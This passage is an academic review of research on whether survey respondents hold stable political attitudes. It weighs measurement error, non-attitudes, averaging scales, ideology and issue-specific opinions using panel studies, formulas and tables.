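Longer scales are not always better. Suppose a scale has K questions with an average error variance of v, so that the error variance of the scale is v/K. Adding a question with error variance n changes this to (Kv + n)/(K + 1)². The new figure is larger than the old one when

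n > (2 + 1/K) × v.

Adding a question to a scale makes the scale worse if the question has more than about twice the error variance of the existing ones. If four questions each have an error variance of 1, their average has an error variance of .25. Adding a question with a variance of 2 lowers this to .24, but adding one with a variance of 3 raises it to .28. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that researchers can include mediocre questions but should leave out very bad ones. This rule applies to simple averages. Weighting each question by how well it measures the attitude reduces the damage, since a poor question then counts for little.

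### General values and less informed respondents

Some ANES questions ask about policies, such as government health insurance, and others ask about general predispositions, such as whether society should do more to give everyone an equal chance. Ansolabehere and colleagues built separate scales from the two kinds of question, because a mixed scale might owe its stability to the general questions, and people could have lasting values without having opinions about what the government should do. The policy questions also became much more stable when averaged alone, so the general questions cannot explain the whole result. As Freeder and colleagues note, however, this stability is in broad "issue domains", and a stable score for economic policy is not the same as a stable opinion on health insurance.

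Ansolabehere and colleagues also found that more politically sophisticated respondents had somewhat more stable positions, but this difference was small compared with the difference between single questions and scales. Ansolabehere's slides show a similar pattern for constraint. People with little education show as much constraint when researchers average their answers as highly educated people show on single questions.

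That last comparison is weaker than it may appear, because it averages answers for only one of the groups. Suppose that attitudes on two issues correlate at .6 in both groups, but that single questions have a reliability of .3 among the less educated and .5 among the more educated. Single questions on the two issues will then correlate at .18 in the first group and .30 in the second. Averaging five questions on each issue raises these correlations to .41 and .50. The less educated group's .41 exceeds the more educated group's single-question .30, even though the less educated group's answers still contain more error. Averaging reduces noise whether it comes from vague questions or from respondents who have little idea what they think.

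### Issue scales and votes

If the scales measure something real, they should also predict behaviour. Ansolabehere tested this with models of the presidential vote in 1992 and 1996 that held party identification and general ideology constant. When the model included each economic question separately, the coefficients were small, averaging .09 in 1992 and .07 in 1996, and few differed significantly from zero. Replacing those questions with a single economic scale gave coefficients of .33 and .52. For moral issues, the coefficients for single questions averaged .14 and .12, while those for the scale were .43 and .29.

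Measurement error explains only part of the jump in the coefficients. Questions on the same issue overlap, so a model that includes twenty of them separately divides their joint effect into twenty small pieces, even if everyone answers perfectly. The models with separate questions also accounted for votes slightly better overall than the models with scales, as models with more predictors usually do. The jump therefore exaggerates how much error had hidden the influence of issues. Still, in models of two elections that controlled for party and ideology, all four scale coefficients were several times their standard errors, so the scales were not pure noise.

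### A check by another method

A scale gains precision by combining answers about different policies, so it doesn't show whether people have a stable position on each one. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, approached that question with a multi-trait multi-method model. Researchers normally use such a model when they have measured several traits by several methods, such as questionnaires and observation. It separates the trait's effect on each score from the method's effect. Here the traits were people's positions on different issues, and the survey waves took the place of the methods. The model therefore divides each answer into a lasting position on that issue, an influence that affects many answers in the same wave, and random error.

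If the mood of an election year pushes all of a person's answers to the right, averaging that year's answers will not remove the shift, but a model that compares waves can detect it.

Freeze and Montgomery used the ANES panels of 1972–76 and 1992–96, together with data from The American Panel Survey for 2011–14. The ANES panels had asked identical questions about ideology, health care, aid to minorities, abortion, jobs and the role of women. The newer survey replaced the last two with the minimum wage and gay marriage. For each issue, the model estimates a loading, which is the correlation between a person's lasting position and the answer in one wave. Freeze and Montgomery (2016), in *Why we should be more optimistic about the competency of American voters*, give the averages:

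| Panel | Issue positions | Party identification |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | .772 | .910 |
| 1990s | .802 | .915 |
| 2010s | .897 | .958 |

Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance in one answer that comes from the lasting position. This share averages about 60 percent in the 1970s, 64 percent in the 1990s and 80 percent in the 2010s. Abortion in the 1990s and gay marriage in the 2010s had above-average loadings, around .9 or more in every wave and nearly as high as those for party identification. The higher figures for the 2010s may partly reflect the use of a different survey and different questions.

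Freeze and Montgomery treat loadings above .6 as a sign of stability. This standard is lenient, because at a loading of .6, error and temporary influences account for 64 percent of the variance. Their averages are well above .6. But the model, like Heise's method, cannot distinguish a lasting position from a lasting misreading of the question.

Sophistication again made little difference. Most loadings for unsophisticated respondents were between .70 and .90, only slightly lower than those for sophisticated respondents. The gap was larger for party and ideology than for specific policies. Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020) studied a single issue, immigration, and also found that attitudes were remarkably stable, even through economic and political shocks. They used nine panels and corrected for measurement error in several ways.

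The results on constraint give less support to the view that measurement error explains Converse's findings. In the 1970s panel, even after the model had removed error, positions on abortion correlated at only .207 with ideology. They correlated at –.120 with party identification, so Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to take the conservative side. Much of the weak constraint in the 1970s was therefore real, at least on abortion. Freeze and Montgomery found that issue positions lined up more closely with ideology and party in later decades, mainly because of changes among less sophisticated respondents. They attribute this to the growing distance between the parties, which made it easier for ordinary citizens to see which positions belong together.

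## Whether the error lies in the question or in the respondent

Averaging shows that something in people's political answers lasts for years, and both sides of the dispute can accept that. But the correlations can be exactly the same whether everyone has a position, as Achen holds, or many people have none, as Converse holds.

### One set of correlations, two populations

Suppose a share p of people have fixed opinions, which the question records without error, and everyone else answers at random. Let the two groups have the same average answer and the same variance, V. People with opinions repeat their answers, so the covariance between their answers in any two waves is V. For the random answerers it is zero. The covariance in the whole sample is therefore pV, and dividing it by the variance gives a correlation of p, however far apart the waves are. Heise's formulas then return

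reliability = p × p / p = p

stability = p² / (p × p) = 1.

Suppose p is .4, so that 40 percent of people have perfectly stable attitudes and 60 percent have none. A researcher using these formulas would wrongly conclude that everyone has a perfectly stable attitude, which accounts for 40 percent of the variance in answers. Adding survey waves does not help if researchers look only at correlations, because every new correlation is also .4.

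Converse's test has the same weakness. He reasoned that people who switch sides between the first and second answers must be answering at random, so their second and third answers should be unrelated, and on power and housing they were. But the same result follows if everyone has a real leaning. If someone agrees with a statement 70 percent of the time, the chance that they agree and then disagree is .7 × .3, or .21, and the chance of the reverse is the same. You therefore can't tell which way a switcher leans from the order of the two answers, and the second answer doesn't help predict the third. This is true of any leaning, so both models predict zero correlation among switchers. If the public is evenly divided, they also predict the same correlation among people who repeated their answer.

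These results assume that researchers record only which side people take. If they also record how strongly people agree, and errors are normally distributed, the measurement-error model predicts a correlation of about .1 among switchers, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a group of a few hundred. Converse's test is good at detecting real changes of mind, because people who had changed their minds would stay on their new side. His result on power and housing is therefore strong evidence that few people had done so, but weak evidence that the others were answering at random.

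### Averaging a mixed population

Averaging seems to offer a way out, since a coin-tosser who answers ten questions still has no opinion. Suppose half the sample have a fixed attitude with a variance of 1 and express it perfectly in every answer. The other half answer each question independently at random, also with a variance of 1. When researchers average K questions, the scores of the first half keep their variance of 1, but those of the second half have a variance of only 1/K. Only the first half contribute to the covariance between waves, which stays at .5. So

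correlation = .5 / (.5 + .5/K) = K / (K + 1).

The correlation rises from .50 for one question to .91 for ten, even though the random answerers are no more consistent. It rises because their averages move towards the middle of the scale, where they add little to the variance, so the correlation mainly reflects the people whose averages are spread out.

If the share of opinion holders is p instead of one half, the correlation is Kp / (1 + (K – 1)p), which is the Spearman-Brown formula with p in place of the reliability. The two models therefore predict the same curve for the whole sample and differ only in what they imply about groups within it.

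| Questions averaged | Whole sample, either model | Each half, if everyone has an attitude and the same error | Opinion holders in the mixture | Random answerers in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | .80 | .80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | .91 | .91 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 23 | .96 | .96 | 1.00 | 0 |

The derivation shows that a mixture of people with and without attitudes need not have lowered the correlations that Ansolabehere and colleagues found, although they thought it would have. Their signal-to-noise ratio of .95 fits a public in which everyone's attitude accounts for 49 percent of the variance in their answers, but it fits equally well a public in which 49 percent of people have attitudes and answer without error, while the other 51 percent have none. If the attitudes that exist correlate at .79 between waves, both versions give the same predictions, which came close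 to the reported correlations for one question and for 23.

The stronger link between issue scales and votes also does not settle whether the error lies in the question or in the respondent. People who answer at random weaken the link between single questions and votes, but they weaken it less when researchers average answers into a scale, because averaging moves their scores toward the middle.

Ansolabehere and colleagues would be right if each random answerer's answers were correlated within an interview. Suppose a passing mood makes them correlate at .2 and is gone by the next interview. The random answerers' averages then vary more, and the correlation between interviews for ten-question averages is .78 instead of .91. With more questions, it never rises above .83. Whether a mixture holds the correlations down depends on how people without opinions choose their answers, which averages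 for the whole sample cannot show.

### Patterns of answers over four waves

Individual sequences of answers contain information that correlations leave out. Imagine 1,000 people who take one of two sides in each wave, in an evenly divided public where any two waves correlate at .4. In one version, 400 of them have fixed opinions and 600 toss coins. In the other, everyone leans one way and answers accordingly about 82 percent of the time. Over three waves, 550 people take the same side throughout in both versions. Over four waves, the versions differ:

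| Answers over four waves | 400 fixed, 600 tossing coins | Everyone leans 82–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Same side all four times | 475 | 445 |
| Three on one side, one on the other | 300 | 420 |
| Two on each side | 225 | 135 |

Any other symmetrical spread of leanings with the same correlation gives numbers between these two extremes, so a real public could well be hard to classify.

Hill and Kriesi (2001), in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, analysed a Swiss panel surveyed in four waves between December 1993 and autumn 1995. The questions covered six policies to reduce pollution from cars, such as speed limits and a carbon dioxide tax, which the Swiss were publicly debating at the time. They included only people who answered in all four waves, about 63 percent of those in the first two.

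They used a finite mixture model, which treats a sample as a blend of several groups whose membership is unknown, and estimates each group's size and the probability that a given person belongs to it. In their model, opinion holders never change sides or say they have no opinion, though they can move between mild and strong views. Vacillating changers can give any sequence of answers, and each answer is independent of the last. Durable changers switch sides once, or form an opinion for the first time, and then stay on that side.

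Depending on the policy, opinion holders made up 37 to 58 percent of the sample, vacillating changers 39 to 58 percent and durable changers 2 to 8 percent. The share of people with stable opinions was therefore much larger than Converse had estimated for the power and housing issue.

On five of the six policies, the data ruled out the possibility that vacillating changers were equally likely to agree and disagree. On promoting electric vehicles, for example, they agreed about 70 percent of the time and disagreed 24 percent of the time, while about 90 percent of opinion holders were in favour. Weak but real opinions could produce this pattern, and so could guesses that most people would make in the same direction.

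Hill and Kriesi also presented their results as evidence against measurement error. The answers of a typical vacillating changer had a standard deviation of about 1 across the four waves, compared with less than .4 for opinion holders, and they thought it implausible that people's errors could differ so much. But this difference comes largely from the definitions. An opinion holder can move only between two neighbouring answers on the five-point scale, so the standard deviation of four such answers cannot exceed .58. Someone with a fixed position near the middle would often cross to the other side, even with the same amount of error as everyone else, and the model would classify that person as a vacillating changer. Hill and Kriesi compared their mixture only with simpler versions of it. A stronger test would have compared its fit with that of a model in which everyone has a position and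 the same amount of error. The mixture also had trouble reproducing the two or three most common sequences of answers.

Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, applied the same approach to 544 questions from ten panels, on subjects including politics, religion and morality. On some questions at least 70 percent of people gave stable answers, and on others more than 70 percent vacillated. Overall, vacillation was more common than stability. People who gave stable answers to one political question tended to give stable answers to other political questions, but not to religious ones. This counts against the idea that some people are careless with every survey question. It fits Converse's suggestion that different people care about different issues, though it could also mean that people find questions clearer when they know the subject.

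### Political knowledge

Achen looked for differences between people instead of patterns over time, and found that people's characteristics hardly predicted how much error their answers contained. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, reports that later researchers with richer data have usually found that political knowledge explains some, but not all, of the randomness.

Ansolabehere and colleagues found only a small difference, but they used a coarse measure. As Zaller points out, they compared people with very high or fairly high knowledge with everyone else. Freeder and colleagues divided the 1992–96 ANES panel into five equal groups by political knowledge and constructed scales from the same 25 economic questions in both years. They found these correlations between the two years:

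| Political knowledge | 1 question | 10 questions | 25 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | .22 | .42 | .52 |
| Second fifth | .31 | .60 | .70 |
| Middle fifth | .38 | .65 | .70 |
| Fourth fifth | .37 | .68 | .75 |
| Highest fifth | .49 | .80 | .86 |

Each group contains only about 107 people, but the gap between the lowest and highest fifths is far too large to be due to chance. The three middle groups differ little from one another, which helps explain why a comparison of two broad groups found so little difference.

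The lowest fifth's results fit neither of the simple models. If these people had fixed economic attitudes and made independent errors, a correlation of .22 for one question should rise to .88 for the average of 25. A mixture of opinion holders and coin-tossers should also reach .88, but the actual figure was .52. Random misreadings of particular questions cannot explain the shortfall, because averaging 25 answers would remove most of their effect. Either these people's general economic views changed a good deal in four years, or they hardly had such views, so their answers to the 25 questions had little in common.

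Even if less knowledgeable people clearly gave more random answers, that would not show that the questions are sound. As Zaller notes, Achen attributed any extra randomness among less sophisticated people to a failure to understand the question, while Converse attributed it to weak attitudes. A badly worded question may confuse only people who don't already know the subject. The error then depends on both the question and the respondent, and comparing groups cannot assign it to either one alone.

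### Knowing where the parties stand

Freeder and colleagues argue that earlier tests gave mixed results because general knowledge is a poor guide to who has stable opinions. A person can know many facts about politics without knowing which party favours a particular policy. They think a better guide is whether someone knows which positions belong to the left and which to the right, or what Converse called "what goes with what".

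To measure this, they used panels in which people had placed the parties or candidates on the same policy scales as themselves: ANES panels from the 1970s and 1990s, a 1976 election panel, two British panels from the 1990s and early 2000s, and their own two-wave survey from 2015–16. They counted people as knowing the parties' positions on an issue only if, in both waves, they placed the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the more conservative one. Requiring this in both waves reduced the number of lucky guesses counted as knowledge. People who placed both at the same point, or who said they did not know, counted as not knowing.

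The 1972–76 panel had four suitable economic questions, on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. Freeder and colleagues averaged each person's own positions on the four and correlated the averages over time. They did the same with five other four-question scales.

| Issues on which people placed the parties or candidates correctly | 1972–76 panel | Average of the six scales |
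|---|---|---|
| None | .36 | .34 |
| One | .55 | .44 |
| Two | .54 | .52 |
| Three | .79 | .67 |
| All four | .88 | .82 |

The difference of .48 between the top and bottom groups is much larger than the average gain of .18 from using four questions instead of one, and larger than the difference of about .3 between the highest and lowest fifths in general knowledge. Three of the six scales come from overlapping periods of one British panel, so the six results are not independent. Only 8 percent of people in the 1972–76 panel placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, so the figure of .88 comes from a few dozen people. Even so, the difference was large in five of the six scales. It was smallest in the 1976 election panel, where the interviews were close together and even people who placed nobody correctly had a correlation of .68.

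Freeder and colleagues used these results to estimate how many people have stable views. They treated a correlation of .70 or more as moderately stable and counted everyone in the groups that reached it. By this measure, roughly 25 to 50 percent of Americans had stable views, depending on the panel. They also found that people who knew the parties' positions were usually stable only if they agreed with their own party, as 70 to 80 percent of them did on any given issue. Adjusting for this lowered the estimate to between 20 and 40 percent. The British estimate, before this adjustment, was about 60 percent in the mid-1990s and 40 percent later in the decade.

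The estimate depends on the .70 threshold and on treating each group as either stable or unstable, although a group with a correlation of .60 probably contains many people with firm views. It also depends on how well surveys measure knowledge of the parties. Turney (2021), in *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, tested a different question format in an experiment and found that the usual format probably understates what less educated people know. Freeder and colleagues had thought they were more likely to be overestimating this knowledge.

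### How far the Freeder results reach

The correlation between a group's answers over time depends on how widely its opinions are spread as well as how steady they are. Suppose nobody changes their mind and the error variance is 1 in both groups. If opinions have a variance of 4 in one group and .5 in the other, the first group's answers will correlate at .80 and the second's at .33. These figures are very close to the actual correlations, and people who knew the parties' positions did have more extreme scores on the scales.

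Freeder and colleagues replied that the difference in spread may itself be informative, because it means that the answers of people who know the parties' positions contain more signal relative to noise. They also measured stability in two other ways, one of which was whether people stayed on the same side of the scale. That measure does not fully answer the worry, because the answers of someone far from the midpoint can contain more error without crossing it.

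The other measure was how many points people moved, which should be about the same in both groups if they have fixed opinions and equal error. The average movement was .76 points on a seven-point scale, and people who placed the parties correctly on four issues moved about .3 points less than people who placed them correctly on none. So the spread does not fully explain the difference in stability. The difference is smaller than the correlations suggest, though, and the model accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in how far people moved.

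Averaging answers to several questions raises their correlation over time only if the questions measure a common attitude. Among people who placed the parties correctly on no issue, adding questions hardly raised the correlation. Freeder and colleagues inferred that these people's opinions really were unstable, since averaging should have removed the error. But suppose people in this group have firm opinions on taxes, jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities, and the four opinions are unrelated across the group. If each question has a reliability of .36, each answer will correlate at .36 over time. Averaging four answers divides the variance of the opinions and the variance of the errors by the same amount, so the average will also correlate at .36.

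People who do not know the parties' positions are the most likely to have such unrelated opinions. Freeder and colleagues report that their answers were more spread out than other people's on single questions but less spread out on the scales, because they took liberal positions on some issues and conservative positions on others. Random answers would produce the same pattern. The evidence is therefore strong that many people have no stable general position on economic policy, but much weaker that they have no stable opinions on particular policies.

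Freeder and colleagues also compared each person's answers on different issues, which avoids the problem with scales. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they knew where the parties stood on it. Fixed traits, such as how carefully someone listens to questions, cannot explain this. But people might understand the question better on issues they follow. To rule that out, Freeder and colleagues relied on the finding about agreement with one's own party, since a better understanding of the question should also steady the answers of people who disagree with their party.

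Measurement error could also produce that finding, because first-wave answers determined who counted as agreeing with their party. Suppose that 90 of 100 partisans who know where the parties stand share their party's position. Nobody changes their mind, but each answer has a 10 percent chance of misreporting the person's position. In the first wave, 18 people will appear to disagree with their party, although nine of them actually agree with it. In the second wave, half of those 18 will appear to switch sides, compared with 11 percent of the 82 who appeared to agree. A cleaner test would use one wave to determine who agrees with their party and later waves to measure stability.

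### Politicians and the public

Comparing politicians with the public tests the same idea on people who are extremely knowledgeable about politics. If bad questions cause the instability, politicians should give unstable answers to them too. Converse could not test this properly in his study because he had no panel of politicians and had reworded the questions for the candidates. Converse and Roy Pierce, and separately M. Kent Jennings, later put identical questions to both groups and, according to Freeder and colleagues, found much more stable opinions among elites.

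Asking both groups identically worded questions answers the objection about question form, but two others remain. Politicians probably hold more widely spread positions than the public, which would raise their correlations even if their answers contained just as much error. They also know the bills and arguments behind a vague phrase, so the same question can be clearer to them. The comparison shows that answers can be stable without better questions, but better questions might still help everyone else.

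Freeder and colleagues make a similar argument from party identification, where a single question gives answers as stable as a scale of 25 policy questions. They find it implausible that measurement error alone could explain this. But Americans use the labels "Democrat" and "Republican" in everyday life, and few policy questions use terms that familiar.

### Asking again in the same interview

Researchers could also repeat an identical question within one interview, before respondents have had time to reconsider. People who answer at random should contradict themselves as often within the interview as they do between interviews two years apart. People with real but passing views should be consistent within the interview but not between interviews. However, someone with no opinion can remember the first answer and repeat it, and someone who misreads the question may misread it the same way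 ten minutes later.

The Finnish survey came close to this design. It repeated its questions within a month, and its change of response scale made it harder to repeat an answer from memory. If all the random error it found came from people who answered at random each time, independently of their earlier answer, they would make up about 23 percent of respondents, far fewer than Converse estimated. But some people who answered at random the first time could still have remembered which side they took, so the true share could be higher.

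People do contradict themselves in long conversations. The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed 28 Americans about equality. One of them, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, because he thought the rich were mostly undeserving but was also angry at people on welfare who refused to work. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, acknowledge that Hochschild's sample was not representative and that pressing people to think critically may have created some of the ambivalence.

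### Mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman developed a third explanation from such cases. Most people, they argue, have no fixed position on most issues but carry reasons for both sides, which they call considerations. In their account, people answer a question by averaging whichever considerations are at the top of their minds, and that depends partly on chance and partly on what they have thought about recently. In a 1987 survey with two waves a month apart, they asked people to say what came to mind about three policy questions. About 75 percent showed some ambivalence when they did this before answering, compared with 36 to 48 percent when they explained an answer they had just given. One teacher strongly favoured more government spending in May because of a crisis in education, but in June wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. People's remarks also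 matched their answers closely, with correlations averaging about .7 when they explained themselves afterwards, though they may have been justifying answers they had reached in some other way.

If this is right, a person's answers have a stable average, which depends on their mix of considerations, and a random part, which depends on which ones come to mind. The measurement-error model has the same form, and asking more questions makes the average more precise for the same mathematical reason. Freeder and colleagues write an answer as a true attitude plus noise from three sources: the question, the considerations that happen to come to mind, and ignorance of where the parties stand. Averaging can reduce all three kinds of noise, so the rise in correlations shows how much noise there was but not which sources it came from.

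More elaborate statistical models have not yet separated these sources. Nepaul and Stern (2026), in *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, modelled several attitudes at once with data from the General Social Survey. They allowed for lasting differences between people, events that affect everyone in a given year, and the influence of one attitude on another. For attitudes to immigrants and to spending on the military, welfare and the environment, most of the variance still came from short-lived shocks. These could be random measurement error, differences in how people use the response scale, or changes in the considerations people have in mind, and only the last would mean that the attitudes had changed.

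## What the stable score represents

If a researcher averages enough answers to remove almost all random error, and people's averages hardly change between interviews, then the averages measure something that lasts. It could be an opinion about a particular policy, such as government health insurance, or a broad leaning to the left or right that influences answers about many policies. It could also be only a statistical summary, which stays the same because the answers behind it do, but doesn't describe any view the person holds.

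Two invented respondents, Ellen and Frank, answer on a scale from 1 (far left) to 7 (far right) and never change their answers.

| | Health care | Taxes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Frank | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both averages are stable. Frank's indicates well what he wants on either issue. Ellen's makes her look moderate too, although she is firmly left on health care and firmly right on taxes. Asking more questions on these two subjects would not correct this, because her average contains no random error to remove.

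### Distinct opinions on distinct issues

Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argued that many Americans are like Ellen. Broockman's national surveys covered 12 issues, including immigration, abortion and taxes, and described seven specific policies on each, numbered from left to right. Point 3 was the typical position of Democratic politicians, point 4 was usually the status quo, and point 5 was the typical position of Republican politicians. Points 1 and 2 were very liberal policies that few Democratic members of Congress supported, and points 6 and 7 were to the right of most Republican politicians.

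Most people's average answer was close to 4. But on the typical issue, only 18 percent chose point 4, and about 45 percent chose one of the four extreme policies. Broockman also scored people's ideology from 21 yes-or-no questions, using a standard statistical model. People with middle scores were no more likely than people at either end to choose moderate policies on the seven-point questions.

Broockman also put the seven-point questions to a convenience sample of state legislators. On the typical issue, 18 percent of them chose the moderate policy, the same share as among the public, and a slightly smaller share than among the public chose an extreme one. But the legislators' averages were further from the middle, because a legislator who was on the left on one issue was usually on the left on the others. Comparing averages would therefore suggest that legislators want more extreme policies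 than the public does, when the main difference is that each legislator's positions fall more consistently on one side.

Broockman interviewed 515 people again about two months later to test whether people like Ellen are really moderates whose answers vary because of random error. If answers reflected only ideology and random error, a person's first answer on abortion should predict their second answer on gun control about as well as it predicts their second answer on abortion. The correlations averaged .56 for the same issue and only .13 for different issues.

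Some questions may reflect ideology better than others, which would raise the same-issue average somewhat, but not enough to produce a gap this large. If ideology were the only lasting influence, an average of .13 between 12 different issues would limit the same-issue average to about .39. The average would reach that limit only if some questions measured ideology perfectly and the rest not at all.

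The same-issue correlation would also rise if people remembered their first answers or misread a question the same way twice. But in related work with Douglas Ahler, Broockman found that opinions at odds with a person's general ideology strongly predicted that person's later choices, which misreadings should not do. Broockman also points out that Achen's estimates of correlations between policy areas were usually low, even after he corrected for error.

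### Ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, used Broockman's two-wave data to estimate how much each influence contributes. Their model gives each person a position on each issue in each wave:

position = bθ + ν + ε.

Here θ is the person's position on a single left-right dimension and is the same for every issue, while b is how strongly ideology influences answers on a given issue. ν is the person's lasting departure from what ideology predicts on that issue, and ε is whatever differs between the two waves. Ellen would have a θ near the middle, a ν far to the left on health care, and a ν far to the right on taxes.

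The position is a point on a continuous scale that the model divides into seven segments, one for each possible answer. The model treats the three parts as unrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance. Lauderdale and colleagues averaged each part's share of that total over 13 questions, then repeated the analysis for the more and less politically knowledgeable halves of the sample.

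| Share of variance (percent) | Everyone | Less knowledgeable half | More knowledgeable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 14 | 12 | 23 |
| Stable issue-specific opinion | 42 | about 37 | about 39 |
| Instability | 45 | 51 | 38 |

The issue-specific share for each half is what remains after subtracting the other two shares. Ideology accounts for more in the halves, on average, than in the whole sample because the model let each half have its own left-right dimension. The whole-sample figures are uncertain by about three or four percentage points either way.

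These are shares of variance, not of people, so they do not show whether everyone's answers are unstable or only some people's are. The two stable shares add up to 56 percent, which matches the same-issue correlation of .56, and the ideological share is close to the correlation of .13 between issues. This match does not independently confirm Broockman's result, because the figures come from the same interviews.

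The split varied considerably by issue. Ideology mattered most on Medicare, taxes, Social Security and health care. Opinions on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but a person's other positions predicted them poorly. Answers about trade unions were both unstable and unrelated to ideology, so non-attitudes are most likely on that issue.

The boundary between a broad leaning and a set of separate opinions depends partly on the statistical model. When Lauderdale and colleagues allowed a second ideological dimension, the share due to ideology rose from 14 to 24 percent and instability stayed the same, so the increase came from what they had previously counted as issue-specific opinion. For example, someone who is left-wing on economics and right-wing on social questions looks idiosyncratic in a one-dimensional model, but a second dimension can capture that pattern.

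These shares help explain why averages can be stable even when ideology accounts for little of the variance in any one answer. Suppose each question covers a different issue, with 14 percent of the variance due to ideology, 42 percent to issue-specific opinion and 44 percent to instability. If the issue-specific opinions are unrelated, averaging K answers keeps all the ideological variance and divides the other two components by K.

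| Questions averaged | Correlation between waves | Share of the average's variance due to ideology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .56 | .14 |
| 10 | .81 | .62 |
| 25 | .90 | .80 |

The average becomes a stable and fairly pure measure of ideology. But ideology accounts for only a quarter of the variance in people's lasting positions on a single policy (.14 out of .56).

Lauderdale and colleagues had only two waves, about six weeks apart, so they could not separate random error from real changes of mind. But they tested whether people had moved left or right on many issues at once and found very little sign of it. Their issue-specific share also includes any misreading of a question that a person repeated in both waves.

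### Sorting people into types

The decomposition describes a population, whereas Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, tried to classify individuals. They reasoned that a real centrist mixes liberal and conservative answers in a predictable way. For instance, a centrist would oppose raising the minimum wage to $20, which is a conservative answer, and oppose cutting it to $5, which is a liberal one. Ellen's mixture would not follow such an order. Their model has three classes of respondent:

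- Downsians, named after the economist Anthony Downs, have one left-right position, which determines the probability of each of their answers.
- Conversians have genuine opinions that a single left-right position predicts poorly. In the model, they all have the same probability of saying yes to a given question, and this probability can differ from question to question.
- Inattentive respondents say yes to every question with a probability of one half.

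Fowler and colleagues applied the model to surveys of more than 280,000 Americans between 2012 and 2018, and to a smaller 2010 survey with 133 policy questions. The model classified about 73 percent of respondents as Downsians. Many of these respondents had positions near the middle, and Fowler and colleagues concluded that most people who give mixed answers are genuine centrists.

Fowler and colleagues checked this against two questions from the 2010 survey, on abolishing the minimum wage and on raising it to $15. Downsians near the middle were much more likely than other respondents to reject both. On a separate set of questions, these centrists were also less likely than liberal or conservative Downsians to take positions that fewer than 35 percent of respondents shared. Broockman had found no such difference. Fowler and colleagues suggest that inattentive people, whom Broockman did not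 separate out, may have made the middle look more extreme than it is.

*Moderates* (Broockman and Lauderdale 2025), a reply to the original paper of the same title, objects to how the model represents Conversians. Suppose Grace is Ellen's mirror image, firmly right on health care and firmly left on taxes. Because all Conversians share one set of probabilities, the class can fit Ellen or Grace but not both. If it fits Ellen, the model will probably place Grace near the middle of the Downsians and so count her as a centrist on both issues, although she holds firm views on each. Geometrically, Downsians can lie anywhere along a line while Conversians must cluster around a single point, and more people will be close to a line than to a point.

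Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 15,000 people answering 75 questions on 15 issues. A third of them had views on each issue that were unrelated to their views on the others, yet the model wrongly classified three quarters of this group as Downsians. In another test, they simulated people who all formed their answers by the same process, keeping the correlations between questions from the real surveys. The model classified about the same share as Downsians as it had in the real data. The 73 percent figure therefore seems to reflect how strongly the answers correlate, and it is poor evidence about how many people are ideologues.

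This criticism does not account for the minimum wage result, since the centrists did reject both proposals. But people with a wide range of views could have rejected both. The federal minimum was $7.25 in 2010, so someone who wanted to raise it to $12 would also have said no to both. Broockman and Lauderdale point out that a single yes-or-no answer can never show that a person holds a moderate view. They recommend asking the same people about many issues in several waves, with a range of policies to choose from each time.

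In the *American Political Science Review*'s *Conversation with Authors*, a member of Fowler's team agreed that existing data had many limitations and that questions with more gradations would help. The researcher expected these questions to show more people in the middle. Broockman used seven-point questions, which have those gradations, and found few people in the middle on any given issue.

### Newer evidence from panels

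Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty (2026), in *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, also tested the split between ideology and separate opinions, using a British panel. They found some support for each of three accounts of people's opinions. Some opinion is ideological, and some is unstable or copies the position of the person's party. But meaningful opinions that fit no general ideology are also widespread, and they influence people's political choices.

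A stable opinion on a single policy may be weak evidence of a person's values. *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?* (Dias, 2025) used two panels with more than 22,000 people in total to compare two possible anchors for opinions: party positions and basic values, such as concern for other people's welfare. People usually kept an opinion that matched their party's position, even when it conflicted with their values. Opinions that matched their values but not their party's position were relatively unstable. Many opinions that look like settled convictions may therefore reflect party loyalty.

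*The Impact of Values on Issue Stances* (Vishwanath, 2025) is more favourable to values, finding that in six American panels between 1992 and 2020, traditionalist and egalitarian values predicted changes in people's policy positions at least as well as party or ideology did. Both findings could be right, since values might lead people to change their minds while party loyalty keeps them from changing back. The choice of values may also matter. Dias avoided specifically political values because they can be hard to distinguish from policy opinions, and egalitarianism is open to that objection.

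### The true score of a coin-flipper

The measurement-error model avoids these questions because of how it defines a true score. The definition that Alwin applied to surveys comes from classical test theory, which Lord and Novick (1968), in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, set out in full. The true score, T, is the answer to expect from a person whose memory is wiped before each repetition of the question, and the error is the difference between an actual answer, W, and T. In symbols,

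T = E(W)

E(W – T) = E(W) – T = 0.

If the true score is a person's attitude, researchers have to assume that errors average zero. Here the true score is defined as the person's average answer over hypothetical repetitions of the question, so errors average zero by definition and no data could contradict this. But the true score then includes anything that affects the person's answers in the same way every time, such as a constant bias from the question's wording. *Reliability*, a chapter of the textbook Individual Psychometrics, therefore calls the term "something of a misnomer".

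As Erikson noted, even people who answer at random have a true score in this sense. Suppose Henry knows nothing about a series of policies and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to favour each one. If 1 means in favour and 0 means against, his true score is .5 × 1 + .5 × 0, or .5. Over 100 questions, his average will fall between .4 and .6 about 95 percent of the time, and it will probably do so again at the next interview. Asking more questions would measure his true score more precisely, but he would still have no opinion about the policies.

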